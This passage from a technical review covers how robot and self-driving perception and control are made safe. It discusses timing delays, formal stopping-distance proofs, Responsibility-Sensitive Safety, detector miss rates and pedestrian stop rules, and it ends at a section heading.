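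Changing only the scheduler can greatly shorten response time. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) tested a simulated Autoware system in which lidar data arrived every 100 milliseconds. The standard scheduler always finished within that time. Two alternatives, one favouring the most frequent tasks and the other the most urgent, cut the worst-case response time by 63 percent, to under 25 milliseconds. The test covered only the path from the lidar to the collision estimator on a benchmark workload, so the percentage reduction would be much smaller on a robot with a slow neural network.

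Passing messages between programs also takes time. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how ROS 2 programs convert each sensor reading to a standard format, pack it, send it, unpack it and convert it again. With high-rate cameras and lidar, packing and copying can account for most of the communication delay.

### Why the slowest cases matter more than the mean

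A robot that responds fast enough on average can still hit someone when a response is slow. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in a thousand occurs about every 100 seconds. Most of these delays are harmless because nobody is close, but over a year of a fleet's operation, some will happen just as a person steps in front of a robot.

The mini-vehicle's highest reported delay was 308 milliseconds, about five times the median. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle would travel 46 centimetres during that delay, compared with 9 centimetres during the median delay.

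The worst-case execution time is hard to find. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues explain in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* that modern processors make execution times highly variable, with a long tail of rare slow runs. Testing may never produce the slowest run, and a bound calculated from the hardware can be too pessimistic to be of much use. They criticise the common practice of adding a margin, such as 50 percent, without knowing where the system becomes unsafe.

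Adding up the worst-case delay of each stage gives a safe total if the individual bounds are right. Long delays can coincide because the stages are rarely independent. An overloaded or overheated processor slows all of them, and so can a crowded scene. The total would look too cautious if the stages were independent, since five one-in-a-hundred delays would then coincide only once in ten billion frames.

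### Scenes that slow the detector

Pham and colleagues found that each additional detected object added about 0.8 milliseconds to Apollo's lidar detection time. Crowded scenes were rare in their data (fewer than 0.3 percent of sweeps had more than 50 detections), so they built harder scenes from recorded drives in nuScenes, a public dataset.

They modified the lidar data by scattering random points just outside the real objects, copying existing objects to positions about three metres away, or moving objects closer together. The first two changes were meant to make the detector propose more candidate objects. It has to compare these with one another to remove duplicates, and in the worst case the work grows with the square of the number of candidates.

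The slowdown depended on the detector. Copied objects raised the average detection time of CenterPoint, the model used in Autoware, by 11.5 milliseconds. They had almost no effect on PointPillars, the model used in Apollo, which slowed by up to 6.2 milliseconds when noise was added. Moving the objects together had little effect on either model.

These increases are small on their own, since a car at 50 km/h travels 16 centimetres in 11.5 milliseconds. Dropped data can have a larger effect. Both systems skip to the newest sweep when the detector falls behind, and copied objects raised CenterPoint's estimated share of dropped sweeps to about 16 percent.

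Apollo dropped 53 percent of its lidar sweeps even on unmodified scenes, partly because the recordings had 20 sweeps a second, twice Apollo's default rate. Its detector handled about 8.5 a second, so at the default rate it would still drop sweeps, but closer to 15 percent of them.

Pham and colleagues then removed the dropped sweeps from the input of a program that predicts the paths of other road users. Added noise increased the deviation at the end of the predicted path by up to 0.34 metres with PointPillars, but the change with CenterPoint was not statistically significant. At most two sweeps in a row were missing, a gap the predictor could bridge. Only 18.5 percent of the cars in these scenes were moving, so scenes with more moving cars might give larger errors.

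A complete Autoware system did worse in simulation. In the original scene, the car drove 60 metres and changed lanes in 30 seconds. After Pham and colleagues added four vehicles to the adjacent lane, the car stopped and never completed the lane change, even when the way was clear. The share of sweeps that took more than 100 milliseconds rose from 13.8 to 23 percent, while detection accuracy stayed the same.

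They traced the failure through the software. When an object went undetected for more than a second, the tracker deleted it, so it had no history when it reappeared. The predicted paths became poor and the planner kept replanning, which took still more computing time. This is one demonstration, and the added vehicles changed the traffic as well as the computing load. Running the same scene on a faster computer would separate the two effects.

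### Scoring a detector against the present

Most benchmarks compare a detector's output with the frame it came from, however long the detector took. By the time a robot can use that output, the objects may have moved. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 19 centimetres during Apollo's lidar detection alone.

*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) included this delay in the score by comparing the detector's latest finished output at each moment with where the objects were at that moment. An accurate but slow detector fell from 38.0 to 6.2 on a 100-point scale. Detectors that balanced speed and accuracy scored higher, and forecasting the objects' motion recovered part of the loss.

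They also found that a detector can sometimes give fresher results by waiting briefly before it starts. With Apollo's timings, the detector may become free when the newest sweep is 96 milliseconds old. If it starts at once, it spends the next 116 milliseconds processing that sweep. If it waits 4 milliseconds, it can use a new sweep, captured 100 milliseconds later.

Yang and colleagues (2022) later built the forecast into the detector. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception*, they trained a fast detector to predict where objects would be in the next frame. This compensates for one frame of delay if the detector finishes before that frame arrives. It cannot help with a person who was hidden in the earlier frames, and the average score is weak evidence of whether a particular robot could have stopped.

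### Large models on robots

Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can recognise hazards that an ordinary detector has no category for, but they are far slower. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) used one to work out rules such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign, and tested the system in simulation and on Spot, a four-legged robot.

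The model took an average of 4.37 seconds to produce its rules. Locating the relevant objects and areas took another 0.75 seconds, and adjusting the robot's motion took 0.04. A person can walk about 8 metres in those 5.16 seconds.

The safety guarantee is that the robot would complete 90 percent of its trips without entering an unsafe area. The calculation capped the speed at 0.35 m/s and assumed a delay of about three seconds, which gives the robot three looks at a hazard while it covers four metres. With the measured delay of 4.37 seconds, it would get only two if the model handles one image at a time. Keeping three looks would require slowing to about 0.3 m/s.

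Larger models were not reliably better. Ravichandran and colleagues compared five on 100 images, using a data-centre graphics card:

| Model | Average delay (s) | Correct safety rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.2 | 75 |
| Llava 13B | 2.7 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1 | 88 |
| Llava 34B | 6.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 26.6 | 75 |

Asking Gemma 3 27B to skip its written reasoning cut the delay to 2.8 seconds, but its accuracy on safe areas fell from 91 to 61 percent. Smaller or specially trained models may shorten these delays, but a model would have to be many times faster to match even the lidar pipeline.

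For this reason, the system pairs the slow model with a fast controller. The model updates a map of safe and unsafe areas every few seconds. The controller checks the planned motion against the latest map ten times a second. It changes the motion as little as possible to keep the robot in a safe area, and it can always command a stop.

The controller reacts quickly only to what is already on the map. In some simulated failures, the model identified the right rule only after the robot had entered the unsafe area. The same would happen with a worker who stepped out between two updates, so a robot near people needs a separate, fast sensor path to its brakes. The slow model can still help with stationary hazards, such as a wet floor or a line of cones.

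### Deadlines that follow the situation

A fixed deadline for every frame is too strict in an empty hall and may be too lax in a narrow aisle. With 10 metres of clear floor ahead, the example robot has about six seconds to respond to a standing person, but with 2.1 metres it has only 0.9 seconds. Software could run a slower, more accurate detector in the first case and switch to a faster one in the second.

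The robot can also extend the deadline by slowing down. At 1.0 m/s, the deadline grows from 0.9 seconds to almost 1.8. The robot should calculate the deadline from the distance its sensors show is clear, because a deadline based on detected people would be longest when the detector had missed someone.

Xu and colleagues make the related point that missed deadlines matter far more during a sharp correction than in steady motion. They describe rules that allow some misses, such as no more than three in a row, and methods for checking how far the system can stray from its intended path under those rules. If a stage runs every 100 milliseconds, the example robot travels 45 centimetres during three misses.

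### Timestamps and stale data

If each measurement includes its capture time, later stages can calculate its age and estimate where each tracked object is now. This works only if the clocks agree. The mini-vehicle had three independent clocks, in the camera node, the chassis and the host computer. A difference of 50 milliseconds between clocks would misplace a walking person by 8 centimetres.

Forward prediction corrects the estimated position of a known object but leaves the response time to a new one unchanged.

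Processing only the newest data keeps delays from building up. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this approach in racing software designed for 75 m/s, a speed at which a vehicle travels 75 centimetres in 10 milliseconds. The racing team also continuously traces the timing of each program to find bottlenecks.

When fresh data stop arriving, the robot needs a rule for what to do. Xu and colleagues describe two common ones, which are to hold the last command or to set the command to zero. If the last command was to drive at 1.5 m/s, holding it keeps the robot moving towards anything that has appeared since the data stopped. Setting the command to zero stops the robot if the command is a wheel speed, but releases the brakes if it is a braking force.

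A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop when data are too old. It should check when the data were captured, since a backlog can deliver old images at regular intervals. In the lidar budget above, the data behind a new motion command can be about 440 milliseconds old even when everything is working, so a shorter time limit would cause unnecessary stops. With a limit of 500 milliseconds, the example robot can travel 75 centimetres on old data before the watchdog triggers a stop, and the controller and brakes add another 18 centimetres.

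Safety scanners have similar built-in checks. SICK's scanner switches off its safety outputs if its cover is too dirty. It can also do this if it has detected nothing for a long time, which suggests that someone has tampered with it.

### Keeping the stop on board

Running a large neural network on a remote computer saves weight and power on the robot, but it adds communication delay to the response time. Xu and colleagues warn that variable network delays can undermine timing guarantees. The typical delay of the mini-vehicle's wireless link was within 10 milliseconds of that of a comparable wired system, but this is weak evidence of how either would behave on a congested network or in a part of a warehouse with poor reception.

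They propose combining a fast, less accurate estimate from the robot's own computer with a slower, more accurate one from the cloud. A designer can divide safety functions the same way, letting the remote model choose routes or lower the speed limit while the robot's own sensors and computer control the stop. If the connection fails, the robot loses the cloud estimate but can still brake for a person in front of it.

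## Proofs that a robot can always stop in time

The stopping formulas give the distance a robot needs to stop in a single encounter. Over a working day, a robot makes thousands of speed and steering decisions around people who may turn or speed up at any moment, and testers can try only some of the combinations of decisions and movements. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, but it applies to a model of the robot, so it holds for the real machine only as far as the model is accurate.

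*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) proves several such results for wheeled robots. Its model combines the equations of motion with a control program that repeatedly brakes, stays stopped or sets off on a new curve. Speeds, delays and braking appear as symbols, so a single proof covers every robot that fits the model. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each step. For the main result on moving obstacles, the researchers wrote 12 lines of hints, and the software filled in about 52,000 steps in four and a half minutes.

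### Four notions of safety

A proof that a robot is safe has to specify which collisions it rules out, because it cannot rule out all of them. Someone can always walk into the robot while it is parked.

Static safety means that the robot never hits anything that stays still.

Passive safety also covers moving people and vehicles. It means that no collision happens while the robot is moving, as long as these people and vehicles stay below a known top speed. They can otherwise move in any way, including changing direction instantly and repeatedly. Passive safety still holds if someone runs into the robot after it has stopped.

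A passively safe robot can still stop somewhere dangerous, such as right in front of a forklift that can no longer brake in time. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. The extra distance is the other vehicle's stopping distance. For a forklift travelling at 3 m/s, with a driver who reacts in one second and brakes that slow it at 2 m/s², this adds 5.25 metres.

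Passive safety counts obstacles on all sides, so a robot might have to stop for someone close behind it even though driving on would widen the gap. Under passive orientation safety, the robot is responsible only for what lies within its field of view, and it must be able to stop before leaving the area it could see. Anyone who comes from outside that area is responsible for keeping clear of the robot. Mitsch and colleagues consider this suitable for roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the robot is heading. They think stopping for someone behind may be right among pedestrians.

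### The passive-safety condition

Before the robot accelerates or chooses a new curve, its distance from every obstacle must be greater than:

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration, A its maximum acceleration and V the top speed of the people around it. The delay ε is the longest the robot can take to react, including sensing, computing and motor or brake delay, so it corresponds to the response time T.

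The first two terms are the robot's braking distance and the distance a person can walk towards it while it brakes. In the last bracket, ε(v + V) is how much the gap closes during the delay if the robot holds its speed, and Aε²/2 is the extra distance the robot covers if it is accelerating. Accelerating also leaves the robot moving Aε faster at the end of the delay, so it takes longer to stop. Multiplying the bracket by A/b gives the extra distance the robot and the person cover as a result.

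If A is zero, the condition is the same as the earlier sum for a person walking towards the robot. The example robot, at 1.5 m/s with a delay of 0.4 seconds, then needs 3.6 metres. If it might be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the person appears, it needs 4.55 metres. A refined version of the proof uses the acceleration the robot has chosen instead of the maximum, so a robot that holds its speed needs only 3.6 metres.

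The proof works by induction over the robot's decisions. While the robot is moving, its distance from every person must exceed v²/(2b) + Vv/b, the distance it needs if it brakes at once. If it brakes for a time t, the required distance shrinks by vt − bt²/2 + Vt, and the gap between the robot and the person closes by at most that much, so the gap still exceeds the required distance. If the robot accelerates instead, the longer condition ensures that the gap will still exceed the required distance at its next decision. The robot starts at rest and may set off only if the longer condition holds, so the gap exceeds the required distance whenever the robot is moving.

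This argument does not use predicted paths. The robot already allows for each person walking straight at it at top speed, so an identity switch or a wrong velocity estimate cannot invalidate the argument. As a result, the robot must keep a large clearance around everyone, including people walking away.

### Speeds through doors and corridors

Mitsch and colleagues calculated the highest speeds that satisfy the conditions in a corridor, where the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, and in a doorway, where it is 0.25 metres away. The published results for moving obstacles contain misprints: two corridor speeds are swapped, one doorway speed is given as 1 m/s instead of zero, and the safe distances repeat those for fixed obstacles. The table uses the values from the formula instead. A speed of zero means that the robot must not start moving.

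| A (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | ε (s) | V (m/s) | Corridor, fixed / moving obstacles (m/s) | Doorway, fixed / moving obstacles (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.48 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 1.09 / 0.69 | 0.47 / 0.18 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.85 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 2.08 / 1.30 | 0.85 / 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.43 / 0.40 | 0.56 / 0 |

At 1 m/s, the robot in the top row needs 0.61 metres of clearance from a fixed obstacle and 1.70 metres from one that can move at 1 m/s.

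The doorway speeds are low partly because the condition ignores direction. A door frame 0.25 metres to the side counts as much as a wall 0.25 metres ahead. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that measures the distance from the obstacle to the robot's intended curve, which allows some tight turns the simpler condition forbids.

The delays in the table are also very short. The safety scanner budget in the previous section was 0.21 seconds at the worst alignment, and that delay would reduce the top robot's corridor speed among moving obstacles from 0.77 to 0.47 m/s. With the lidar pipeline's average delay of 0.73 seconds, the robot could not start moving.

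A robot can recover some speed by assuming a separate top speed for each obstacle, so that a door frame counts as fixed and only people count as moving. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety for this case too, with any number of obstacles. However, the robot must then classify obstacles correctly. If it labels a crouching worker as a box, it assigns the worker a top speed of zero, and the proof no longer applies.

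### Stopping within the visible area

A robot cannot keep its distance from someone it cannot see. Passive orientation safety therefore requires a clear distance ahead, which means the robot must always be able to stop before reaching the edge of the area it can see. Something might be standing just beyond that edge, and braking when it comes into view could be too late.

On a curve of radius r, a robot whose field of view spans an angle γ (in radians) travels a distance γr before it leaves the area it could see at the start. This distance must be greater than:

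v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

With a 90-degree camera, the example robot can see 1.57 metres of its path around a turn of one metre radius. It needs 1.35 metres to stop if it holds its speed of 1.5 m/s until it brakes, so it may take the turn. If it might accelerate at 1 m/s² before braking, it needs 1.88 metres and has to slow down before the turn.

In an aisle, a rack often limits the view more than the camera does, so a designer can use the distance to the hidden area instead of γr. This protects a worker standing still around the corner but not one who walks out, because the condition has no term for the worker's speed. Under passive orientation safety, people outside the visible area must avoid the robot until it can see them, but a rack that hides a worker usually blocks the worker's view of the robot too.

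To cover that worker, a designer would have to assume that a person is about to walk out at top speed from behind the end of each rack. With the end of a rack 2.1 metres ahead, this assumption would more than halve the example robot's highest safe speed, as calculated earlier.

### A braking trajectory in reserve

If a crowded aisle or a slow computer keeps the planner from finding a safe new path in time, the robot in Mitsch and colleagues' model brakes along its previous curve. It checked that it could stop there before it started along that curve, so it always has at least one safe option.

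*Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* builds the same reserve into a complete trajectory planner. Before the robot drives, a calculation finds every place it could reach while following any of a continuous family of short trajectories, allowing for error in how closely the real robot tracks them. While the robot is moving, the planner rules out the trajectories that could touch a detected obstacle and chooses among the rest. Every plan includes a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as a stop, which the robot carries out if no new plan is ready in time.

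The sensors need a minimum range, and each plan a minimum duration, so that the robot always has a safe plan or a stop available. The developers tested the method on a Segway-type robot that drove at up to 1.25 m/s and replanned every 0.5 seconds, and on a small car that drove at 1.5 m/s and replanned every 0.375 seconds. Both robots avoided randomly placed boxes in dozens of demonstrations, and simulated robots stayed safe in thousands of runs.

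The proof covers only static surroundings, and the boxes did not move. The reserved braking path can become unsafe if someone walks into it, unless the planner also allows for how far people can walk before the robot stops. If the detector missed a worker when the robot checked the path, the robot may hit the worker even if it brakes exactly as planned.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars follow one another at less than their full stopping distance because the car in front also needs room to stop. Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that accounts for this, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017).

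They begin their argument for a mathematical model with the limits of test driving. They aim for at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. To demonstrate this by test driving alone, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

The main RSS rule sets the minimum gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives it in this form, with simplified symbols here:

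d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b₁) − w²/(2b₂)

The rear car travels at v, responds within ρ seconds, accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The front car travels at w and brakes no harder than b₂. The first three terms add up to the distance in the static-safety condition, and the last term subtracts the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h and can brake at 7 m/s². The following car takes 0.4 seconds to start braking and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The minimum gap is then 7.3 metres, about a third of the distance the following car needs to stop.

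A gap below the minimum counts as dangerous (*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, 2019), and the following car must then make a "proper response", which here means braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of the rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane, where both cars are responsible for avoiding a collision.

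RSS guarantees that a car will not cause an accident, which is weaker than guaranteeing that it will not be in one. A car surrounded by others cannot avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) compares leaving such cases out of the guarantee to assuming that no comet will strike the road. If another driver causes a crash by cutting in recklessly, the proof still holds because the automated car is not to blame.

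The values of the parameters are harder to defend than the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a safe gap on an icy hill is very different from one on a flat, dry road, and that hardly anyone would want a car that always left enough room for ice. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets and proving safety separately for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the set that matches the road it is on.

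Choosing the wrong braking value can lead to a collision. If worn tyres limit the following car's braking to 4 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 7 m/s², the minimum gap rises from 7.3 to 18.9 metres. A car that kept to 7.3 metres could hit the front car at a relative speed of about 26 km/h.

The formula also needs the true gap and the true speeds of both cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the car makes safe decisions if its hardware and software work without error, and they handle sensing errors separately. They require at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect each object. They argue that, with this redundancy, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate the sensing, instead of a billion hours.

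The saving depends on the subsystems failing independently. If they do, two subsystems that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But heavy spray can blind a camera and a lidar together, and detectors trained on similar data may all miss the same unusual posture. Such shared failures could make the true rate of simultaneous failure far higher than calculated.

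### How the guarantees depend on perception

Mitsch and colleagues extended their proof of passive safety to robots with imperfect measurements and brakes. Each extension adds a margin for an error of known maximum size. The table shows the effect on the example robot at 1.5 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². It also includes a case with faster people.

| Assumption | Change to the condition | Distance needed (m) |
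|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements, people walk at up to 1.6 m/s | None | 4.55 |
| Robot knows its position to within 0.1 m | Add 0.1 m | 4.65 |
| Robot knows its speed to within 0.1 m/s | Replace v with v + 0.1 | 4.83 |
| Brakes deliver at least 80 percent of their nominal force | Replace b with 0.8b | 5.36 |
| People run at up to 3 m/s | Set V to 3 | 6.88 |

Errors in a detected person's position can be handled similarly, by enlarging the person's outline by the largest possible error. This could compensate for a single-camera system that places short workers too far away, if the maximum error is known.

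These margins help only while the real errors stay within the bounds. Suppose a designer assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s, and the robot begins to accelerate with a person 4.55 metres away. If that person runs towards it at 3 m/s, the robot is still moving at about 1 m/s when they collide. Designers can choose a bound that covers most measurements, such as 95 percent of them, but the proof then gives only a probability of safety.

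None of these margins covers a missed detection. Enlarging a person's outline by half a metre has no effect if the software doesn't detect the person. The robot checks its distance from every object it has detected, finds enough room and accelerates, which the proof permits.

Passive orientation safety covers only collisions with obstacles that the model classes as visible, which is a weakness when detection fails. Mitsch and colleagues suggest that a real robot can treat an obstacle as visible if its sensors deliver a distance to it. A worker in plain view whom the detector misses would then count as invisible, and the robot could hit the worker without contradicting the theorem.

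A runtime monitor called ModelPlex compares the robot's behaviour with the model while the robot drives. It checks, for example, that no measured obstacle exceeds the assumed top speed and that the robot accelerates only when it has enough room. If a check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe action such as a stop. This can catch software bugs and some wrong assumptions, but the monitor relies on the same measurements as the controller, so it cannot detect a person missing from those measurements unless it has another source of information. Perception Simplex, covered in a later section, provides such a source by checking the main detector against a simpler detector.

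Missed detections of limited length are easier to handle. If a detector never misses a visible person for more than three frames in a row, a designer can add those frames to the delay ε. At 20 frames a second, this adds 0.15 seconds and increases the distance the example robot needs from 4.55 to 5.44 metres. An earlier version of the same work (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists a margin for intermittent sensor failure, but its formula appears to concern gaps in the robot's measurements of its own position, and the 2017 version leaves it out.

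The limit of three frames is hard to justify. A test can show that a neural network has not yet missed anyone for longer than that, but the network may keep missing a worker who is in an unusual posture, or half hidden by a pallet, until the worker or the pallet moves.

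## Detection errors and stop decisions in recorded data

Recorded drives and pedestrian video can show how long a detector's misses last and which misses would have changed a stop decision. The usual accuracy scores measure neither, because they average over frames, while a collision depends on consecutive frames in a single encounter.

### Missing someone in every frame

Recall is the share of real objects that a detector reports. Suppose its recall is p in each frame, and the camera captures n frames between the moment a person comes into view and the last point at which braking can prevent contact. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the person in all n frames is:

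(1 − p)ⁿ

The example robot needs 1.35 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s. If a standing person comes into view at 2.1 metres, the robot has half a second, or ten frames at 20 frames a second, to detect them in time to stop. A detector with a recall of 0.9 would miss the person in all ten frames about once in ten billion encounters. With a recall of 0.5, this would happen about once in a thousand.

These odds depend strongly on speed. At 1.8 m/s the robot needs 1.8 metres to stop, which leaves three usable frames. The detector with a recall of 0.9 then fails once in a thousand encounters, and the one with a recall of 0.5 fails once in eight.

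*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) applies this model to a robot arm working near a person's hand, and explicitly assumes independence. It compares three versions of a detector. The most accurate had an average recall of 90.4 percent and took 49 milliseconds per frame, while the least accurate had 89.0 percent and took 30 milliseconds. In critical encounters, with the hand at most half a metre away, the modelled collision probability was 0.55 for the most accurate version and 0.46 for the least accurate. The most accurate version processed fewer frames before contact, and its small gain in recall did not make up for that.

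### Misses that persist

The formula does not hold when misses cluster. Two detectors can both have a recall of 0.9 if one misses everybody in a random tenth of the frames and the other never detects one person in ten but always detects everyone else. They get the same score on a frame-by-frame test, but over ten frames the first leaves one person in ten billion undetected, while the second leaves one in ten.

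Real detectors probably fall in between. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.95 for 99 percent of people and 0.1 for the other 1 percent, who are crouching or half hidden. Its average recall is 0.94, but it misses about one person in 290 in all ten frames, and nearly all of those missed are in the 1 percent. Raising recall for the other 99 percent to 0.99 would improve the average to 0.98 but prevent almost none of these failures.

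Misses also cluster at long range. In one example, *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) shows a real pedestrian whom the detector first found 2.5 seconds before a collision would have occurred, after missing them at every larger distance. The paper describes this as typical of longer tracks. With 2.5 seconds' warning and a response time of 0.4 seconds, a car at urban speed can stop in time on a dry road. If rain limits its deceleration to 4 m/s², it cannot stop in time above about 60 km/h. Counting every frame since the pedestrian came into view as a chance to detect them would greatly overstate the car's chances of doing so in time.

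In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues calculated the probability of repeated misses for a real lidar detector. They devised the stopped-car scenario used in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, in which a crash takes fourteen misses. In 1,479 frames of ordinary traffic from KITTI, a public driving dataset, the detector missed the car ahead 5.2 percent of the time. If the misses were independent, the probability of a given run of fourteen would be about 10⁻¹⁸.

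Salay and colleagues were more cautious, counting any fourteen misses among the 55 frames of the longest approach, consecutive or not, and raising the miss rate to 6.7 percent to allow for sampling error. This gave a probability of at most 1.15 in 100,000 per approach. In crowded scenes the measured miss rate was slightly lower, at 4.5 percent, but because they had only 67 such frames, a larger allowance for sampling error raised the rate to 11 percent and the probability to about 2 in 1,000.

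Crowded scenes made up about 4 percent of the data but contributed almost 90 percent of the combined bound, which was 1 in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed one such approach every 500 metres, so the bound allows up to one crash every 5,000 kilometres. This bound is far too weak to show that the car is safe, mainly because the data contained so few crowded frames.

The calculation still assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. A detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one in 10,000 stopped cars were never recognised, those cars alone would add as much risk as the whole calculated bound. A test on about 1,500 frames would probably contain none of them.

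### Confirming and keeping tracks

A tracker that requires several detections to start a track needs more of the usable frames. The table gives the probability that such a tracker has not confirmed a person after ten frames, assuming misses are independent.

| Recall per frame | One detection is enough | Three detections in total | Three detections in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 2.7 million | 1 in 190 |
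| 0.7 | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 2 |

With a recall of 0.9, the average wait for three detections in a row is 3.7 frames. With a recall of 0.5, it is 14 frames, or 0.7 seconds at 20 frames a second, and the example robot travels about a metre in that time.

In return, confirmation prevents unnecessary stops. If reflections cause a false detection in 1 percent of frames, independently, a robot that stops for any detection will stop about every five seconds. If it requires three detections in a row, it will stop about every 14 hours.

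But false detections can persist too. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) assume that most false detections of vehicles are stationary features that look like a vehicle from a certain angle. Such a feature can produce three detections in a row almost as easily as a real vehicle. Confirmation therefore works best against brief noise, and it always delays the response to real people.

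A robot could require fewer detections to slow down than to stop. If it slowed down after one detection and stopped after three, a brief false detection would only slow it a little. If the detection was of a real person, the robot would already be slowing while the tracker confirmed it.

Coasting a track through missed frames makes the robot less likely to miss a danger, but it can keep the robot stopped for someone who has already left, and the estimated position gets worse with time. If a person walking at 1.6 m/s stops just as the detector loses them, the estimated position is 1.4 metres off after 0.9 seconds.

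How long a tracker should coast, keeping a track without new detections, depends on whether misses are independent. In a KITTI example from Motro and Ghosh, a lidar detector missed a steadily tracked car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Suppose the tracker had assigned a 99.9 percent probability that the car was there. After the three misses, that probability falls to 11 percent if the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a 5 percent chance, but only to 87.5 percent if it allows for the car to stay undetectable for a while.

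One tracker accounts for this by giving each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that can persist from frame to frame. The hidden state improved tracking with all three detectors tested. It helps a robot keep track of a worker it has already detected, but doesn't help it detect one it has never detected.

### Two stop rules on pedestrian video

In October 2026, Taiwo and Ekechi measured how a camera's errors affect a simple stop decision. They used video of 898 pedestrians in three outdoor scenes (ETH, Hotel and Zara01) from the public ETH and UCY datasets. Each recording includes the pedestrians' ground positions, marked by hand 2.5 times a second.

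The researchers placed imaginary stationary robots, 30 centimetres in radius, on a one-metre grid across each scene. For each combination of robot, pedestrian and frame, the software had to choose whether to stop or proceed. A pedestrian counted as in danger if the gap to the robot was below a threshold, which was 0.5 metres in the main results.

The study compared two stop rules. The planar rule stops the robot when the full distance across the ground is below the threshold. The lateral rule uses only the sideways distance in the camera's view and ignores depth, which a single camera estimates poorly. The sideways distance cannot exceed the full distance, so with correct positions the lateral rule stops the robot whenever the planar rule does. It also stops the robot for people who are far in front of or behind it but in line with the camera.

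With the hand-marked positions, the planar rule is correct by definition. Given the same positions, the lateral rule missed none of 73,026 dangerous events across four thresholds, but only 5.6 to 31.9 percent of its stops were justified. The robots stood still for 22 to 52 percent of the time with nobody inside the threshold. In an earlier laboratory test with one participant, Taiwo and Ekechi also found no missed danger but unnecessary stops in 65 percent of frames. The new results show that the rule alone can cause this pattern, even when perception is perfect.

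They then replaced the true positions with estimates from the video. The detector's recall was 0.43 in Zara01 and 0.26 in Hotel. In a six-frame trial on ETH, where the camera looks almost straight down, recall was 0.09, so they left ETH out of this part.

The best position estimates came from mapping a point on the body, such as the ankles, onto the ground using the camera's known geometry. The typical error was 0.59 metres in Zara01 and 0.51 in Hotel. Scaling each person to average body proportions, a method similar to Haug and colleagues', gave errors of 1.72 and 1.39 metres.

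The table shows the results for the best estimates. The last rule for each scene adds a safety margin equal to two standard deviations of the estimated position error.

| Scene and rule | Danger missed (% of samples) | Dangerous events with no stop at all (%) | Stops that were justified (%) | Time robots stopped unnecessarily (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zara01, planar | 56.7 | 45 | 64.5 | 1.1 |
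| Zara01, lateral | 38.8 | 28 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| Zara01, planar with margin | 37.9 | 29 | 27.3 | 11.7 |
| Hotel, planar | 77.5 | 71 | 63.8 | 1.1 |
| Hotel, lateral | 70.6 | 62 | 16.8 | 14.6 |
| Hotel, planar with margin | 65.2 | 54 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

The first three columns show results for each pedestrian separately. The last column shows results for robots that stop if any pedestrian triggers the rule. In Zara01, these robots had lower miss rates, at 13.0 percent with the lateral rule and 40.6 percent with the planar rule. Some of their stops were presumably correct by accident, because someone other than the pedestrian in danger triggered them.

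The margin worked well when the position estimates were accurate. Across both scenes and all four thresholds, it missed no more danger than the lateral rule, and it caused fewer unnecessary stops in seven of the eight cases. When positions were estimated from body proportions, the margin multiplied the number of unnecessary stops compared with the planar rule, because the errors were so large that the margin covered much of the scene.

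### Dividing the blame between rule and perception

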